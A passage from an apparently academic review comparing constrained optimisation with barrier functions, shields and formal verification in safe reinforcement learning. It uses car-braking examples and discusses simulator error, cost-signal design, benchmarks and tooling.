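The difference grows when the task changes. If the obstacle becomes a second car travelling ahead at 10 m/s, the cost signal is still 1 for a collision, so the constrained method needs no new formula. The barrier function, however, now has to include the other car's speed and how hard it might brake. If both cars can brake at 5 m/s², a following car at 20 m/s needs a gap of 30 m, because it takes 40 m to stop and the leading car moves another 10 m before it stops. If the leading car can brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 6.25 m and the required gap is 33.75 m. The designer must decide which braking rate to assume for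 an unknown driver.

With two other cars ahead in the lane, the state has five variables: two gaps and three speeds. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability at four variables. The constrained method would need more training, but its program would stay almost the same.

Most of this work goes into the certificate rather than the filter around it. Krasowski and colleagues found action replacement the easiest correction to implement for continuous actions, and they describe a backup controller combined with a reward penalty as simple. A company that already has a verified emergency-braking system could therefore add a learned policy with little extra effort, but a designer who starts with only a simulator would first have to produce the certificate.

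Constrained optimisation is easier to start with, but it isn't necessarily the easier way to obtain strong evidence of safety. To show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a constrained policy crashes on fewer than one drive in a million takes about three million crash-free drives. A certificate replaces most of those drives with an argument about the model, though someone still has to test the model.

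Both barrier functions and Lagrangian methods also need tuning. A barrier function requires a choice of α, and a Lagrangian method requires multiplier settings, which Spoor and colleagues' experiments showed can determine whether training succeeds. Gu and colleagues cite this as a drawback of primal-dual methods and prefer primal ones such as CRPO, which also don't need a starting policy that respects the limit.

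### The model inside the simulator

One objection to the argument is that constrained optimisation still relies on a model, because someone has already modelled the system in the simulator, including, for example, a car's brakes and the road.

In constrained optimisation, the learning algorithm only has to sample from the simulator. PPO-Lagrangian can be used even if the system's equations aren't polynomial, the action doesn't enter them linearly, or nobody can write them down. A simulator can include tyres that slip, camera images and erratic drivers. A barrier function or a machine-checked proof requires a mathematical description of the same things that covers the worst case.

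The knowledge is still necessary, although this reply is right about convenience. Suppose the simulated brakes deliver 5 m/s², and the policy learns to brake fully from 20 m/s when the car is 45 m from an obstacle. The car stops 5 m short on every simulated drive, so the policy's measured cost is zero. On a real car with worn brakes that deliver 4 m/s², the same policy hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. The constrained policy fails for the same reason the barrier function and the machine-checked proof failed in the earlier examples.

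Queeney and colleagues address this weakness. They point out that simulators may be inaccurate or unavailable, and that a standard CMDP considers safety in only one environment. Their method collects ordinary data and estimates future reward and cost as if each action had led to a somewhat worse state than the one observed. The car never experiences these worse states, so training becomes no more dangerous. In their simulated tasks, they report much better safety under disturbances than with standard constrained training.

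Even here, the designer must specify how much worse the real environment might be. Their experiments measure the difference by comparing the expected change in each state variable with the observed change, squaring the relative differences and averaging them. When the car brakes for a second from 60 m and 20 m/s, good brakes take it to 42.5 m and 15 m/s, and worn brakes to 42 m and 16 m/s. The changes differ by 3 per cent for the gap and 20 per cent for the speed, giving a value of about 0.02. A limit of 0.03 would therefore cover the worn brakes at this step, but a limit of 0.01 would not. Choosing the limit is a judgement about the real car, much like choosing the range of disturbances in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

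A good simulator also helps the rival methods. Model predictive shielding checks an action by simulating the backup controller, so a designer with a fast and accurate simulator already has much of what the method requires. The designer still needs a small region with a proven controller, a reliable measurement of the present state and a simulation that finishes within one control step. With such a simulator, constrained optimisation and this kind of filter differ much less in the external knowledge they need than they appear to in the table.

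### The safe set inside the cost signal

Another objection is that someone has to decide what counts as unsafe whether they are defining a cost signal or writing a formula. For example, a cost signal that equals 1 when the gap falls below zero identifies exactly the same unsafe states as the formula gap ≥ 0. In a doctoral thesis, Fiorino lists heavy reliance on explicit formulation as a limitation of both constraint-based methods and shielding.

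Gu and colleagues say that formal methods need external knowledge to define safe states and safe actions. Constrained optimisation also needs external knowledge to define safe states, in the form of a cost, so the two approaches differ only over safe actions. In constrained optimisation, the policy learns which actions lead to crashes.

The cost signal is still the easier of the two to provide. It only has to label the states the system visits, and it can do so afterwards. A bumper sensor can detect a collision without a formula for the obstacle's shape. People can also label recorded events they can't define, as the crowdworkers did for Safe RLHF.

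Setting the size of the costs and the limit also takes judgement. In their review, Gu and colleagues warn that a loose cost function may not keep the system safe during learning. They add that the designers of benchmarks such as Safety Gym fitted the costs and rewards to each task. Someone who applies PPO-Lagrangian to a new machine has to do this fitting themselves, and a mistake may not show in the training results. For example, if the cost counts collisions with cars but omits cyclists, the measured cost can fall to zero while the policy remains dangerous.

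### Benchmarks built around cost limits

Published comparisons may also exaggerate how well constrained optimisation suits practical problems. Safety Gym gives the learning system a cost at every step, and its first study set the cost limit, but the simulator does not give the system the equations of motion. A Lagrangian method can therefore run on the suite as supplied, whereas Thumm and colleagues had to add a model of the robot and bounds on the obstacles' movement before their shield could run on one of its tasks.

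The usual metrics also favour constrained methods. If a comparison reports average reward and average cost against a limit of 25, a policy with an average cost of 24 passes. A filter that prevents every violation gets no extra credit and may reduce reward.

Later work tends to reuse the same tasks. Ji and colleagues checked their implementations on Safety Gym and on tasks with a speed limit for simulated robots. Gu and colleagues then evaluated PCRPO on OmniSafe's tasks and on a new benchmark of their own. Papers on new constrained methods are easier to write because tasks and baselines already exist. This may explain part of the "relative maturity" that Gu and colleagues give as a reason these methods are popular.

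Benchmarks can favour filters in the same way, as Yun and colleagues' tests did. Krasowski and colleagues call for common benchmarks, but note that comparing filters fairly requires a safety check that all of them can use efficiently. Comparing the three families would also require tasks with both a cost signal and a usable model.

### Tools that reduce the required knowledge

Constrained optimisation's advantage in ease of use depends on the available tools, and the tools for control-based and formal methods are improving. TempestPy makes a shield easier to attach to a training environment, OmniSafe now includes barrier functions, and PS2-RL works with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

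Other methods learn the constraint. ATACOM originally needed a formula for each constraint as well as equations of motion. A later version described by Magliano and colleagues, D-ATACOM, learns from data to predict future violations and the uncertainty of each prediction. Its safety layer then uses a cautious estimate that gives more weight to bad outcomes. Queeney and colleagues mention other methods for unknown dynamics, which correct actions using learned predictions of danger or learned recovery policies.

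These tools reduce the need for some kinds of knowledge more than others. Yun and colleagues say that backup barrier functions shift the difficulty from finding an invariant set to designing a backup policy. Their method learns most of that policy, but it still depends on a reliable model of how the machine moves, as do the verified neural barrier functions described earlier.

Krasowski and colleagues list the need for expertise in verification as one of the main obstacles to wider use. They suggest modular methods that leave fewer engineering decisions to the designer and tune more settings automatically. Such methods would reduce constrained optimisation's advantage in ease of use well before they removed the need for a model.

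### Popularity and safety

The reasons for using constrained optimisation give little indication of how safe it is. Yun and colleagues call constrained methods predominant but warn in the same passage that catastrophic failures can still occur after deployment.

Simulation probably explains much of constrained optimisation's popularity. Violations do no damage in a simulator, so a researcher who works entirely in one can use a method that needs few inputs with almost no drawback, and has little reason to build a certificate. The same choice would be poor for a car that learns on a public road. Krasowski and colleagues likewise advise using constrained optimisation where unsafe actions do little damage.

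*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods in Robotics* (Xie, 2025) repeats Gu and colleagues' argument almost unchanged, then goes further and concludes that constrained optimisation is better at improving task performance while ensuring safety. Its evidence is a comparison from the PCRPO paper on two simulated robots, each of which incurred a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. All four methods compared (PCRPO, PPO-Lagrangian, PCPO and CUP) are constrained algorithms, so the comparison did not include control-based or formal methods.

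That comparison can rank the four algorithms on those tasks, but it included no shield, barrier function or verified controller, so it doesn't support a conclusion about the three families. The experiments by Yun and colleagues and by Sauer, which included both constrained methods and filters, don't support it either.
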